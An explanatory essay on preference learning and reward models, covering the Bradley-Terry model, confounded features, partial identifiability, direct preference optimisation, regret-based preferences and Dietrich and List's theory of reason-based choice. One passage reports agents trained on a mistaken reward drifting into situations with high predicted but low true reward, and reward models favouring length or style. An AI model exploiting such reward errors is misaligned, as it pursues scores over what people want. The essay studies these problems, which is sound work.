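# Learning the reasons behind human preferences, not only the rankings

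## Preferences, features and reward models

Preference learning is a set of methods for using people's choices to model what they want. Someone compares two answers from a chatbot, or two clips of a robot at work, and picks the better one. A program trained on thousands of these choices can predict fairly well which of two new answers people would favour, and developers can use those predictions to train the chatbot or the robot. The statistical methods are old, but their large-scale use in training AI systems dates from about 2017.

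A person's choice between two answers shows which one they preferred, but not whether accuracy or a friendly tone made the difference. Economists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether a learning system needs to learn the reason for a choice, and whether it could.

### What a preference is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It belongs to someone, and it ranks one thing against another without establishing whether either is good. The things ranked are outcomes, which theorists usually describe fully enough that only one can happen. For example, "I prefer a dog to a cat" is too loose because one can own both, so the comparison should be between "a dog and no cat" and "a cat and no dog".

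Theorists commonly add two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. Numbers can represent preferences, with better-liked outcomes getting higher numbers, only if both conditions hold. The numbers show only the order of the outcomes, so scores of 2 and 1 represent the same preference as scores of 200 and 1.

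A learning system has even less information to work with. An outcome ranking records which of two or more options a person preferred, but not why.

### Fitting a reward model to choices

A reward model is a function trained to give higher scores to the options people preferred than to the ones they passed over. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern for much of the later work. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors marked one clip as better, called the two equal, or declined to compare them, and the researchers dropped the pairs they declined. A typical answer took three to five seconds. One neural network learned from these answers to score behaviour, while another, which controlled the robot, learned to act in ways that scored highly.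 About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is easy to recognise but very hard to specify in code.

With language models, the options are answers to a prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard training method, which it says underlies GPT-4, Claude and other leading chatbots. Developers first train the model on good example answers, then fit a reward model to people's pairwise choices, and finally train the language model to score highly on the reward model without changing too much. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but keep the same assumption about how scores relate to choices.

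That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the score of option A. Then the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

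The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a number between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

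To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the choices in the data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

The loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, and the total loss is the sum over all comparisons. The loss for one comparison is 0.13 if the model gave the actual choice a probability of about 0.88, 0.69 if it gave even odds, and 2.13 if it gave about 0.12. Each training step raises the chosen option's score relative to the rejected one's, and the change is larger where the prediction was worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

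The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. In chatbot data, people compare answers to the same prompt, so one could even add a different amount for each prompt without changing the fit, as *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for some tax advice is therefore no evidence that the poem is the better answer.

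The Bradley-Terry model is also a considerable simplification. Ten options make 45 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own probability, but the model has only nine free parameters to fit them all. Having so few parameters lets it predict choices between options that nobody has compared directly, but it also means that the model can't fit some patterns of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone prefers box 1 to box 2 for its nicer red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its nicer green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its nicer blue ball, and finds the other balls equally attractive in each comparison. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, although each choice makes sense once one knows which ball it was based on.

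People also make mistakes, even when one clip is far better than the other, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random. The Bradley-Terry model is still useful despite these problems, because people can use it to predict choices without believing that human values are literally a single number.

### Two boxes and two reasons

A feature is a characteristic that an option has or lacks, or has to some degree. "Feature" is the machine learning term for what choice theorists call a "property". The simplest reward model built on features multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

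*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison in the training data, the person picks a large red box over a small blue one.

Let size be 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, and let redness be 1 for red and 0 for blue. The large red box then exceeds the small blue one by 1 on each feature, so the gap between their scores is the sum of the two weights. A model with weights (2, 0), which ignores colour, and a model with weights (0, 2), which ignores size, both have a gap of 2, so both assign a probability of 0.88 to the person's choice. So does any other model whose weights add up to 2.

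If the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one, the feature difference is (1, −1), and the gap is the weight on size minus the weight on redness.

| Weights (size, redness) | Probability of large red over small blue | Probability of large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The three models have exactly the same loss on the training data, and a thousand more comparisons of the same kind would leave them tied, because the same choices fit two different reasons. On the new pair, the first model predicts that the person will take the large box, the second gives each choice a probability of one half, and the third predicts the opposite of the first.

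The total of 2 is somewhat arbitrary. When a person always picks the same option, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, and Fang and colleagues note that the estimated score of an option that never loses grows without bound. In practice, developers stop training early or add a penalty on large weights. A penalty on the squares of the weights would break the tie in favour of (1, 1), since 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². But that result would reflect the developers' preference for small weights and would not be evidence about the person, who may have wanted only room for the toys.

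A comparison in which the larger box is not the redder one would help. If the person chooses the large blue box over the small red one even once, the loss on that choice is 0.13 for the size model and 2.13 for the redness model. Another remedy is to ask the person for a short reason with each choice, which Hwang and colleagues tested on simulated robots.

### Confounded features

Size and redness are confounded in this example because they always occur together in the data, so we cannot tell from the choices which one mattered. Larger and messier datasets have the same problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of prompts about work, which tend to draw formal answers from a chatbot. If every work prompt gets a formal answer, fitting a model to the data cannot separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the tone. To separate them, every combination of the features must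 have some chance of appearing. If the features occur together often but not always, their effects can in principle be separated, though this may take a great deal of data.

Reward models are often suspected of favoring longer answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats response length and style as features that can raise an answer's score without making the answer any better. A real reward model also learns its own internal features from pixels or text, rather than being given a list such as "size" and "redness", so a developer cannot simply read the weights to see which reason the model has learned.

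A wrong guess does no harm while new cases resemble the old ones. It starts to matter under distribution shift, when a model is used on cases that differ from those it was trained on. Training an agent against a reward model tends to produce that shift by itself. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, an early systematic study of the problem, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained on a mistaken reward moved into situations the comparisons had not covered, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward low.

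More data of the same kind may not solve this problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that several reward functions can fit equally well even with an infinite amount of data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls all the remaining candidates the "feasible set". Some differences within such a set are harmless, like the constant of 5 above, which changes no choice, but the difference between size and redness can change which option is chosen.

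### Motivating, normative and stated reasons

So far "reason" has meant whatever moved the person to choose. Philosophers also use the word in other ways, and a case adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference. Someone vacuums their flat at seven in the morning. They won't have time to do it later in the day. The noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour on one side and disturb a very considerate one on the other.

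Suppose the person vacuums early because it will annoy the first neighbour. That is the motivating reason, the one that moves the person to act. A normative reason is a consideration that ought to count, whether or not it moves anyone. Here the lack of time later counts in favour of vacuuming early, and the disturbance to the considerate neighbour counts against it, even if the person never thinks of that neighbour. When someone knocks to complain, the person says there won't be time later. This stated reason is also a good normative reason, which is probably why it comes to mind, but it isn't what moved the person. The person could be lying, or could sincerely believe it was the real reason.

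These differences affect what the person will do next, even though a record of past mornings looks the same either way. If the inconsiderate neighbour moves out, someone acting from spite will stay in bed, while someone who is short of time will keep vacuuming at seven.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, whose theory supplies much of the vocabulary for this subject, make a similar distinction between motivating and normative reasons in *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013). A motivating reason is one that may affect the preference a person actually has, and a normative reason is one that may affect the preference the person ought to have. They stress that the two can differ greatly. For example, the danger of reckless driving is a normative reason to slow down even for a driver who is unmoved by it. Their definition of a motivating reason is fairly permissive. It leaves open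 how a consideration comes to have its effect, whereas many philosophers hold that people can act for a reason only if they at least believe it to be true.

### Three views and where they part

One view is that a learner needs only a score that predicts people's choices, so rankings suffice and a theory of people's reasons adds nothing useful. The fixed-features view is that people judge options by a set list of features with stable weights. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, identifies this approach as standard in applied decision analysis, where it is called multi-attribute utility theory. The shifting-reasons view is that people focus on only some properties of the options, and that the context can change which ones. Dietrich and List (2016) develop this view formally in *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence*.

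All three can account for someone who always picks the large red box. They come apart on these questions:

- Can choices alone reveal the reasons behind them, if one picks the comparisons well enough, or do some reasons stay hidden however many choices one observes?
- When someone's preference changes, has the person learned something new about the outcomes, changed the weights, or begun to notice a property that played no part before?
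- Why does the preference between two options sometimes flip when a third option joins the menu, or when only the wording changes? If each option has one fixed score, this shouldn't happen.
- Can people say what moved them? If stated reasons are largely invented afterwards, collecting them could make a model worse.
- Do reward models that learn from reasons as well as rankings predict better on cases unlike the ones in their training data?
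- If a system does recover the reasons that move people, and some of them are bad reasons, which ones should it follow?

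## The case for learning from rankings alone

Economists argued for ignoring reasons long before chatbots existed. In the revealed preference tradition, an economist records what people choose from each set of options and looks for a ranking that reproduces those choices. If the choices are consistent enough, such a ranking exists, and the economist can use it to predict what people will buy without knowing why.

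### Choices as the only evidence

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an especially strict version of this idea in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay they first circulated in about 2005. They criticized neuroeconomics, which uses evidence from psychology and brain science to test economic models. They objected to using psychological evidence to decide whether an economic model is right, though they accepted that economists could take ideas from psychology.

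Their main argument is that economists don't need evidence about the mind, whether or not it leads to a theory that makes new predictions. Suppose a psychologist proposes that some overlooked reason influences what shoppers buy. If the new theory predicts different purchases from the old one, economists can test it by watching what people buy, and it no longer matters where the idea came from. If it predicts the same purchases in every situation, it adds nothing that economists set out to explain.

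Gul and Pesendorfer also had a moral worry. Standard welfare economics takes people's preferences as given, whereas an expert who claims to know what would really make someone happy may overrule that person. They called this "a form of social activism". Noah Smith replied in Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) that someone still has to decide how to weigh one person's choices against another's, which is also a value judgement.

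Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, break the behaviourist position into three claims: only choices count as evidence, two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and a good theory represents people as maximising something. A reward model closely matches this description, since developers fit it to choices and it produces a score to maximise.

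### The reply in defence of mental states

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind and not just shorthand for patterns of behaviour. They distinguish a theory's evidence from its subject. Archaeologists have only pots, pans and other broken things as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist could accept choices as the only evidence and still have a theory about states of mind.

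Their positive argument comes from the philosophy of science. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories need them, even though nobody sees one directly. The best theories of economic choice need preferences and beliefs. So economists who regard their subject as a normal science should accept that preferences and beliefs exist for the same reason, unless they have a separate reason to doubt the theories.

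In an interview with Catherine Herfeld, *In Favor of Mentalism in Economics*, List adds that if "she prefers apples" means only that she tends to choose apples, then her preference can't explain her choice. Using it as an explanation would be like explaining why two objects attract each other by defining gravity as the fact that they do.

None of this is a problem for someone who only wants good predictions, but an example that Dietrich and List take from Amartya Sen is harder for that person to dismiss. A dinner guest who would take the biggest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium one. When the large apple has already gone, the guest takes the small one. No single ranking of apples fits both choices, because the first puts medium above small and the second puts small above medium. The guest might care about politeness for its own sake,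 want the host's approval, or have some complicated taste for particular apples in particular situations. All of these explanations fit the guest's choices, but they can lead to different predictions about what the guest would do alone in the kitchen.

Gul and Pesendorfer could correctly answer that the kitchen is just one more choice to observe. But their dilemma concerns theories that agree about every possible choice, and a learner has seen only a finite number of choices. Theories that agree on those can disagree about the next one, and asking the guest may be easier than setting up that choice to observe it.

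Smith gives a similar case from finance. In the standard formula, the price of an asset is the expected value of $m \times x$, where $m$ depends on investors' preferences and $x$ on what they expect the asset to pay. Prices alone can't show whether a swing came from $m$ or from $x$. But if a survey of investors' expectations predicted later prices, anyone could make money from it. Evidence other than choices would then improve predictions of choices, and predicting choices is the one thing a strict believer in revealed preference has to care about. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, goes further, arguing that standard economics already relies on such evidence, because no general procedure for observing choices can reveal certain parts of its content.

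The dilemma still puts a useful burden of proof on anyone who wants to model reasons. They should be able to point to choices that they can predict better by doing so. As of 2015, Smith, who rejects the argument in principle, credited psychology with modest contributions of this kind but could hardly name any from neuroscience.

### Comparisons and large networks

In machine learning the case is more practical. Writing a list of features means guessing in advance what people care about, and the list will probably leave something out. A large network doesn't need one. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, nobody had to specify which movements make up a backflip. If politeness affects which answers people pick, a network trained on enough varied comparisons should learn to respond to it, even if nobody thought to list it. On this view, a network can learn the reasons that affect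 people's choices from the rankings alone.

Comparisons are also easy to collect. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each one a calibrated score. Writing out a reason takes even longer than scoring.

The kind of data the robot experiments used is still standard. A January 2026 survey by Raheja and Pochhi compares seven training methods for language models. None requires anyone to say why an answer was better, and one needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer.

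Direct preference optimisation shows how far developers can take this approach. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the same probability before preference training. If the chatbot has found the best trade-off between scoring highly and staying close to its earlier self, the score must equal

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

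where $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises change and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The $Z(x)$ term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels and developers never have to calculate it. With $\beta = 1$, a chatbot that has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another implicitly scores the first higher by $\log 4$, which means that it predicts people will prefer it 80% of the time. The chatbot has become its own reward model.

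Raheja and Pochhi also point out that annotators want different things. They cite a result that identifying the types of annotator in the data requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. This gives some support to the view that rankings are enough, since the remedy is a longer ranking.

### Writing the reason into the outcome

Perhaps the polite guest was choosing between ways of taking an apple, not just between apples. Taking the medium apple is polite when a larger one is there and greedy when only a smaller one is left, so these are two different outcomes. A single ranking then covers both choices, with "medium, politely" above "small, politely" and "small, politely" above "medium, greedily". Any other reason can be included in the same way, so "taking the last apple, rudely" can be a separate outcome. A ranking over outcomes described in enough detail therefore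 seems to leave nothing out.

Philosophers call this move reindividuation, and some version of it is hard to avoid. Schwarz observes that people care whether taking a biscuit would be polite, and that politeness isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit. A realistic model therefore has to describe the alternatives in enough detail to include politeness.

It is hard to know where to stop. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) discusses two characters with the same pattern of preferences. Maurice, whom the philosopher John Broome invented, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle. He explains that cities are boring and mountains are frightening, but that staying at home to avoid the mountains would be cowardly. Splitting "home" into a cowardly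 and a non-cowardly version removes the cycle, and the explanation makes sense.

Herb wants only the best return on an investment. He picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat, apparently on a whim about which companies are paired. If he may split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", that cycle disappears too.

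A theory that may redescribe outcomes freely forbids no choice. If every option is labelled with the menu it came from, no labelled option appears on more than one menu, so choices from different menus can never conflict. Giving each chosen option a score of 1 and each rejected option a score of 0 then reproduces every choice. Scores assigned this way would fit equally well if the person had chosen differently each time. The theory also predicts nothing, because the options on the next menu will all be new and have no scores yet. List makes the same complaint to Herfeld, saying that such redescription "can easily end up becoming tautological".

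Several philosophers have tried to limit the move. Broome would count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. This rule excuses Maurice but probably not Herb. However, it requires deciding which preferences are rational, and Filipović shows how soon that becomes unclear. Suppose Maurice wouldn't feel cowardly at home but would feel silly, having turned down the mountains only to watch a documentary about them. It isn't obvious whether feeling silly is enough to make the outcomes different.

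James Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer "staying at home, having been offered Rome" to going mountaineering, which is an impossible choice. If he would, the difference between the two ways of staying at home matters to him, and the cycle is harmless. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that the test can examine the wrong option. Another traveller might have the same cycle because going to Rome makes them homesick only when the alternative was staying at home, and this traveller need not pass the test about mountaineering.

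Another difficulty with learning from choices alone is that nobody can actually face the choice Dreier describes, because being offered mountaineering changes what staying at home means. So a record of what Maurice did could never give the answer to the test, though asking him could.

Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes the description of the options already captures everything relevant to the person, and can't determine whether the description is right. The reply seems to me to fall short here if a learner is supposed to rely on it. A ranking can reflect any reason once someone has worked out which differences between the options matter to the person, but working that out is most of the task.

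Reward models come close to the limiting case. They score each answer together with its prompt, so the same answer can get a different score in every conversation. If each prompt comes with only one pair of answers, some set of scores will fit any combination of choices. The network can predict new choices only because it gives similar scores to similar prompts and answers. Which ones it treats as similar depends partly on its design and earlier training, and if it groups the wrong ones together, the comparisons may not correct this.

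### What a fitted score recovers

Pukdee and colleagues work out what developers get from comparison data without assuming that people have scores in their heads at all. They start from the share of comparisons in which one answer beats another, and ask when a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce all those shares. It can do so exactly when every answer to a prompt has some positive strength $h$ such that

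$$\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \frac{h(A)}{h(B)}.$$

When this holds and the model is flexible enough, minimising the usual loss on unlimited data recovers the true shares for the pairs that people compared. This guarantee covers choice probabilities, not the reasons behind them. In the earlier toy-box example, a model that used only size and one that used only redness would both recover the true shares.

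The condition fails for the earlier cycle of three ornament boxes. Suppose each preference in the cycle holds 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds around the cycle gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, but multiplying the ratios of strengths around the cycle always gives 1, so no set of strengths can produce these odds.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit then settles on the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true shares on average. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data.

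| Comparison | True share | Fit with equal numbers of each pair | Fit with ten times as many comparisons of boxes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 over box 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Box 2 over box 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Box 3 over box 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the model rates the boxes as equally good. With extra comparisons of boxes 1 and 2, it gets that pair nearly right and the other two pairs backwards, and ranks the boxes 1, 3, 2. Extra comparisons of boxes 2 and 3 would produce the ranking 2, 1, 3. People's preferences are the same in each case, so the learned ranking depends on the choice of how often to show them each pair.

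How developers produce the answers can matter too. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model always fits the data if the better answer in each pair is drawn from one source and the worse answer, independently, from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of its frequency among the better answers divided by its frequency among the worse ones. For example, if answers differ only in whether they use bullet points, and 60% of the better answers and 20% of the worse ones do, bullet points score $\log(0.6/0.2) \approx 1.10$ and plain text scores $\log(0.4/0.8) \approx -0.69$. The model correctly predicts that when only one answer in a pair has bullet points, it will be the "better" one 86% of the time. It would predict this even if the first source just used bullet points more often and nobody cared about them.

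### Judging the outcome or the decision

The Bradley-Terry formula also does not specify what people are scoring. Researchers usually assume that people comparing clips of behaviour add up the rewards within each clip and prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the expected total reward lost by taking the clip's actions rather than the best available ones.

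For a task without chance events, let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation $s$. Then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big).$$

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps directly away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split in people's preferences. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference of 4 into the logistic function gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip, which seems much closer to what people would do.

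Knox and colleagues compare two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while the other scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. Only the second has lost points for hitting the wall, so the usual model ranks the first higher.

They proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret would identify a reward function with the same best courses of action as the true one. Comparisons based on summed reward don't guarantee this in several settings, including when people choose without random error and when each clip shows only one step. They then collected comparisons from people in a grid world, a simple simulated environment made of squares. Regret predicted those choices better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with it tended to produce better behaviour.

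The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is harder in a field they don't know well. It also assumes that they prefer a sensible decision that turned out badly to a foolish one that turned out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or its outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they use.

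Both models learn from the same clicks, so this result supports using rankings as data. It gives less support to the idea that a learner needs no theory of what people were judging, because the two assumptions produce different rewards from the same clicks.

Regret has not replaced the older assumption in chatbot training, and none of the seven methods that Raheja and Pochhi compare is based on regret. This may be because the two models, as Knox and colleagues note, give identical predictions when both clips start in the same situation, involve no chance events and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to one prompt roughly meet these conditions, but two fragments of a long conversation or of an agent's unfinished work do not.

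## The case for modelling reasons that change with context

A teacher who could have gone into banking might explain the choice by saying "I preferred it". A more useful explanation would be that the teacher saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and banking as a way to make money, and cared more about contributing. Dietrich and List use this example to argue that a ranking of options doesn't yet explain a choice. Economists usually take someone's preferences as given and work out what that person will do. Dietrich and List wanted a theory of how people form those preferences in the first place, by focusing on some properties of the options and ignoring others.

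The idea that people want properties rather than things predates Dietrich and List. Lancaster (1976), in *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (first published in 1966), assumed that goods have characteristics in fixed proportions and that consumers' preferences are for the characteristics, not the goods. For example, someone who buys an orange for its vitamin C has to take a certain amount of sugar with it. Wierenga (1984), in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, points out that treating a product as a bundle of characteristics links economics directly to consumer researchers' multi-attribute models. The philosopher Philip Pettit discussed in 1991 how preferences depend on the properties of the alternatives. Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest added that a property such as politeness can depend on which other options are available. Dietrich and List's main addition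 is to let which properties matter change from one situation to the next, while keeping something else about the person fixed.

### Properties, motivational states and weighing

The theory in Dietrich and List's *Where do preferences come from?* (2010) starts with a set of alternatives and, in its simplest version, uses only yes-or-no properties, such as being vegetarian. It treats a property as more than the list of alternatives that have it, because two different properties can belong to exactly the same alternatives. In some elections, for example, the candidates aged 50 or over might be the same people as those with at least 25 years of political experience, yet a voter could care about experience and not about age.

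A person's motivational state, written $M$, is the set of properties that are motivationally salient for them, meaning the ones they focus on when forming a preference. After developing gallstones, someone who used to choose food for its rich taste may choose it only for its effect on their health. The food is the same, but "healthy" is now in $M$ and "rich" is not.

It usually takes more than knowing about a property to make it salient. Dietrich and List sketch three accounts of what is needed, without choosing between them:

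- The person has to be able to draw the distinction at all. Nobody thinks about whether the number of grains of sand in the world is odd or even, so that property can't affect anyone's choices.
- The person has to understand the property vividly, not just abstractly. A policy maker may know that a policy will lead to war, but have so little idea of what a war involves that this makes no difference.
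- The person has to pay attention to the property or use it as a rule of thumb.

Which of these accounts is right would matter in practice. If preferences depend on vivid understanding, a veteran's story could change the policy maker's preference without adding any facts about the policy. If they depend on attention, a brief reminder might be enough. Leaving that question to psychology keeps the theory general, but Schwarz objects that it is then unclear what "selecting" a property means.

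Some motivational states may also be psychologically impossible. Richard Titmuss compared unpaid blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States and suggested that thinking about the money can crowd out the thought of helping someone. The theory allows for this by specifying which sets of properties can be salient together.

The part of the person that stays fixed is the weighing relation, a ranking of combinations of properties. Together with $M$ it determines what the person prefers:

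$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \;\geq\; \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}.$$

The left side means that in state $M$ the person likes $x$ at least as much as $y$. The $\geq$ on the right is the weighing relation, which compares two sets of properties, not two numbers. We apply the formula by removing every property that isn't in $M$ and checking whether the weighing relation ranks the remaining properties of $x$ at least as high as those of $y$.

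Dietrich and List say the weighing relation could be a set of judgements about which combinations of properties are better, or only a disposition to prefer some combinations to others once those properties are salient. Either way, people need not be aware of it.

### Four cakes

Suppose someone is choosing between four cakes. One is sweet and healthy, one is plain and healthy, one is sweet and unhealthy, and one is plain and unhealthy. Only sweetness (S) and healthiness (H) can become salient, so there are four possible motivational states: both, either one alone, or neither. The person's weighing relation is

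$$\{S, H\} > \{H\} > \{S\} > \varnothing,$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty set, the combination with no properties. Applying the formula in each state gives the following orders, in which $\succ$ means "preferred to" and $\sim$ means "liked equally".

| Salient properties | Preference order |
|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | sweet healthy ≻ plain healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ≻ plain unhealthy |
| Sweet only | sweet healthy ∼ sweet unhealthy ≻ plain healthy ∼ plain unhealthy |
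| Healthy only | sweet healthy ∼ plain healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ∼ plain unhealthy |
| Neither | all four ∼ |

Suppose a person is choosing between the plain healthy cake and the sweet unhealthy one. If both properties are salient, the comparison is between {H} and {S}, and the person prefers the healthy cake. If only sweetness is salient, the comparison is between $\varnothing$ and {S}, because the healthy cake has no salient property, and the person prefers the sweet one. Their preference has changed even though they have learned nothing new about the cakes and still weigh sweetness against health in the same way.

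If any combination of ten properties can be salient, there are 1,024 motivational states, each with its own preference order. A single ranking of the 1,024 combinations of properties generates all of these orders.

In this example, weights can replace the ranking. Health gets a weight of 2 and sweetness a weight of 1, and each cake's score is the sum of the weights of the salient properties it has. The four combinations then score 3, 2, 1 and 0, which puts them in the right order. The fixed-features view corresponds to the special case in which the weights always add up like this and the same properties are always salient.

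The weights also show how a reward model could go wrong. Suppose people choose with some random error, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the total weights are the scores. The chance of choosing the plain healthy cake over the sweet unhealthy one is then 0.73 when both properties are salient, 0.27 when only sweetness is, and 0.88 when only health is. If half of the recorded choices come from people thinking only about sweetness and half from people thinking only about health, the healthy cake wins 57% of the time. A model with one score per cake can match that average, but its prediction will be off by about 30 percentage points for each group. It will also treat the disagreement between the groups as random error, although asking people what they had in mind would explain most of it.

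### Same weights, different behaviour

Dietrich and List apply the theory to the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The salient properties have the form "player 1 gets 2", and both players weigh combinations of them by adding up the amounts mentioned.

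For a player who focuses only on their own payoff, defecting is better whatever the other does, since 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0. A player who focuses on both payoffs does better by cooperating, again whatever the other does, because the total is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when only one does, and 2 when neither does. In this model, the two players weigh money in the same way and differ only in whose money is salient, although we would normally call only the first player selfish and attribute the difference to their values.

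A selfish player may know what the other player stands to lose, and may even have thought about it. In the model, that loss still isn't motivationally salient, because it plays no part in the selfish player's preference. So differences in $M$ don't always reflect differences in what people have noticed.

The same distinction applies to disagreements. Two people who prefer different health policies may focus on different properties, for example if one cares whether everyone can get care and the other cares what it will cost them personally. Or they may focus on the same properties and weigh them differently. A record of who preferred which policy would look the same in both cases. Dietrich and List suggest that people can often deal with the first kind of disagreement by discussing which properties ought to count. They leave open how far discussion can change someone's weighing relation.

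### Two axioms and a theorem

Dietrich and List show, rather than assume, that one stable ranking lies behind all of a person's changing preferences. This follows from two simpler conditions on how preferences depend on what is salient.

Axiom 1 is that only salient properties motivate. If two alternatives have the same salient properties, the person is indifferent between them. For example, someone who thinks only about sweetness is indifferent between two sweet cakes.

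Under Axiom 2, a person's preference between two alternatives stays the same when more properties become salient, provided neither alternative has any of the new properties. For example, someone who has been thinking about health and starts to think about sweetness as well should still prefer the healthy one of two unsweetened cakes.

The second axiom is easier to doubt, and Dietrich and List discuss an apparent counterexample. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. Then the thought that some dinners come with Bordeaux wine becomes salient to him and puts him in a more refined mood. He now prefers the organic restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List answer that the description leaves out another property of the organic restaurant, "the food is sophisticated", which became salient at the same time.

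That is a plausible account of this diner, but a defender of the axiom could answer any counterexample by adding a hidden property. The answer is convincing only if something else suggests he was thinking about sophistication. For example, he might start choosing better restaurants when wine isn't an issue, or mention the food when someone asks.

The theorem also requires the collection of possible motivational states to be closed under intersection, which means that whenever two states are possible, the state containing only the properties they share is possible too. Given this condition, a person's preferences across all their motivational states satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if a single weighing relation generates them all through the formula above.

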